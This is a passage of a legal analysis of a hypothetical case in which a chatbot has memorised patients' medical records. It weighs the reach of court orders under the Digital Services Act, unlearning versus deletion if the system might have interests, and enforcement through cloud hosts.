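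B's court would also have to consider how far the order should reach. Under the Digital Services Act, an order against illegal content should normally take effect only in the country that issued it, unless the rights at stake require more. Blocking the chatbot in A alone would not protect the patients, because people elsewhere could still ask it about them. So there is a good case for stopping it everywhere.

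Whether to delete the system is harder to decide if it might have interests. A court would order a person who had memorised the records to keep quiet, but would not order that person's death. If engineers could reliably remove the records from the model, B's court should prefer that to deletion. If they could not, the court could keep the only copy offline, though some patients would reasonably object to anyone keeping their records in any form. If the system has no interests, the case for deletion is much easier to make, because the company should not profit from records it had no right to take.

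B's court might still refuse to recognise the order, perhaps because the operator is an important local employer. The cloud company would still be bound by A's order and would have to stop hosting the chatbot. B could fine the company or seize its local machines, but to keep the chatbot running, B would need a host with no significant business in A, or a data centre of its own.
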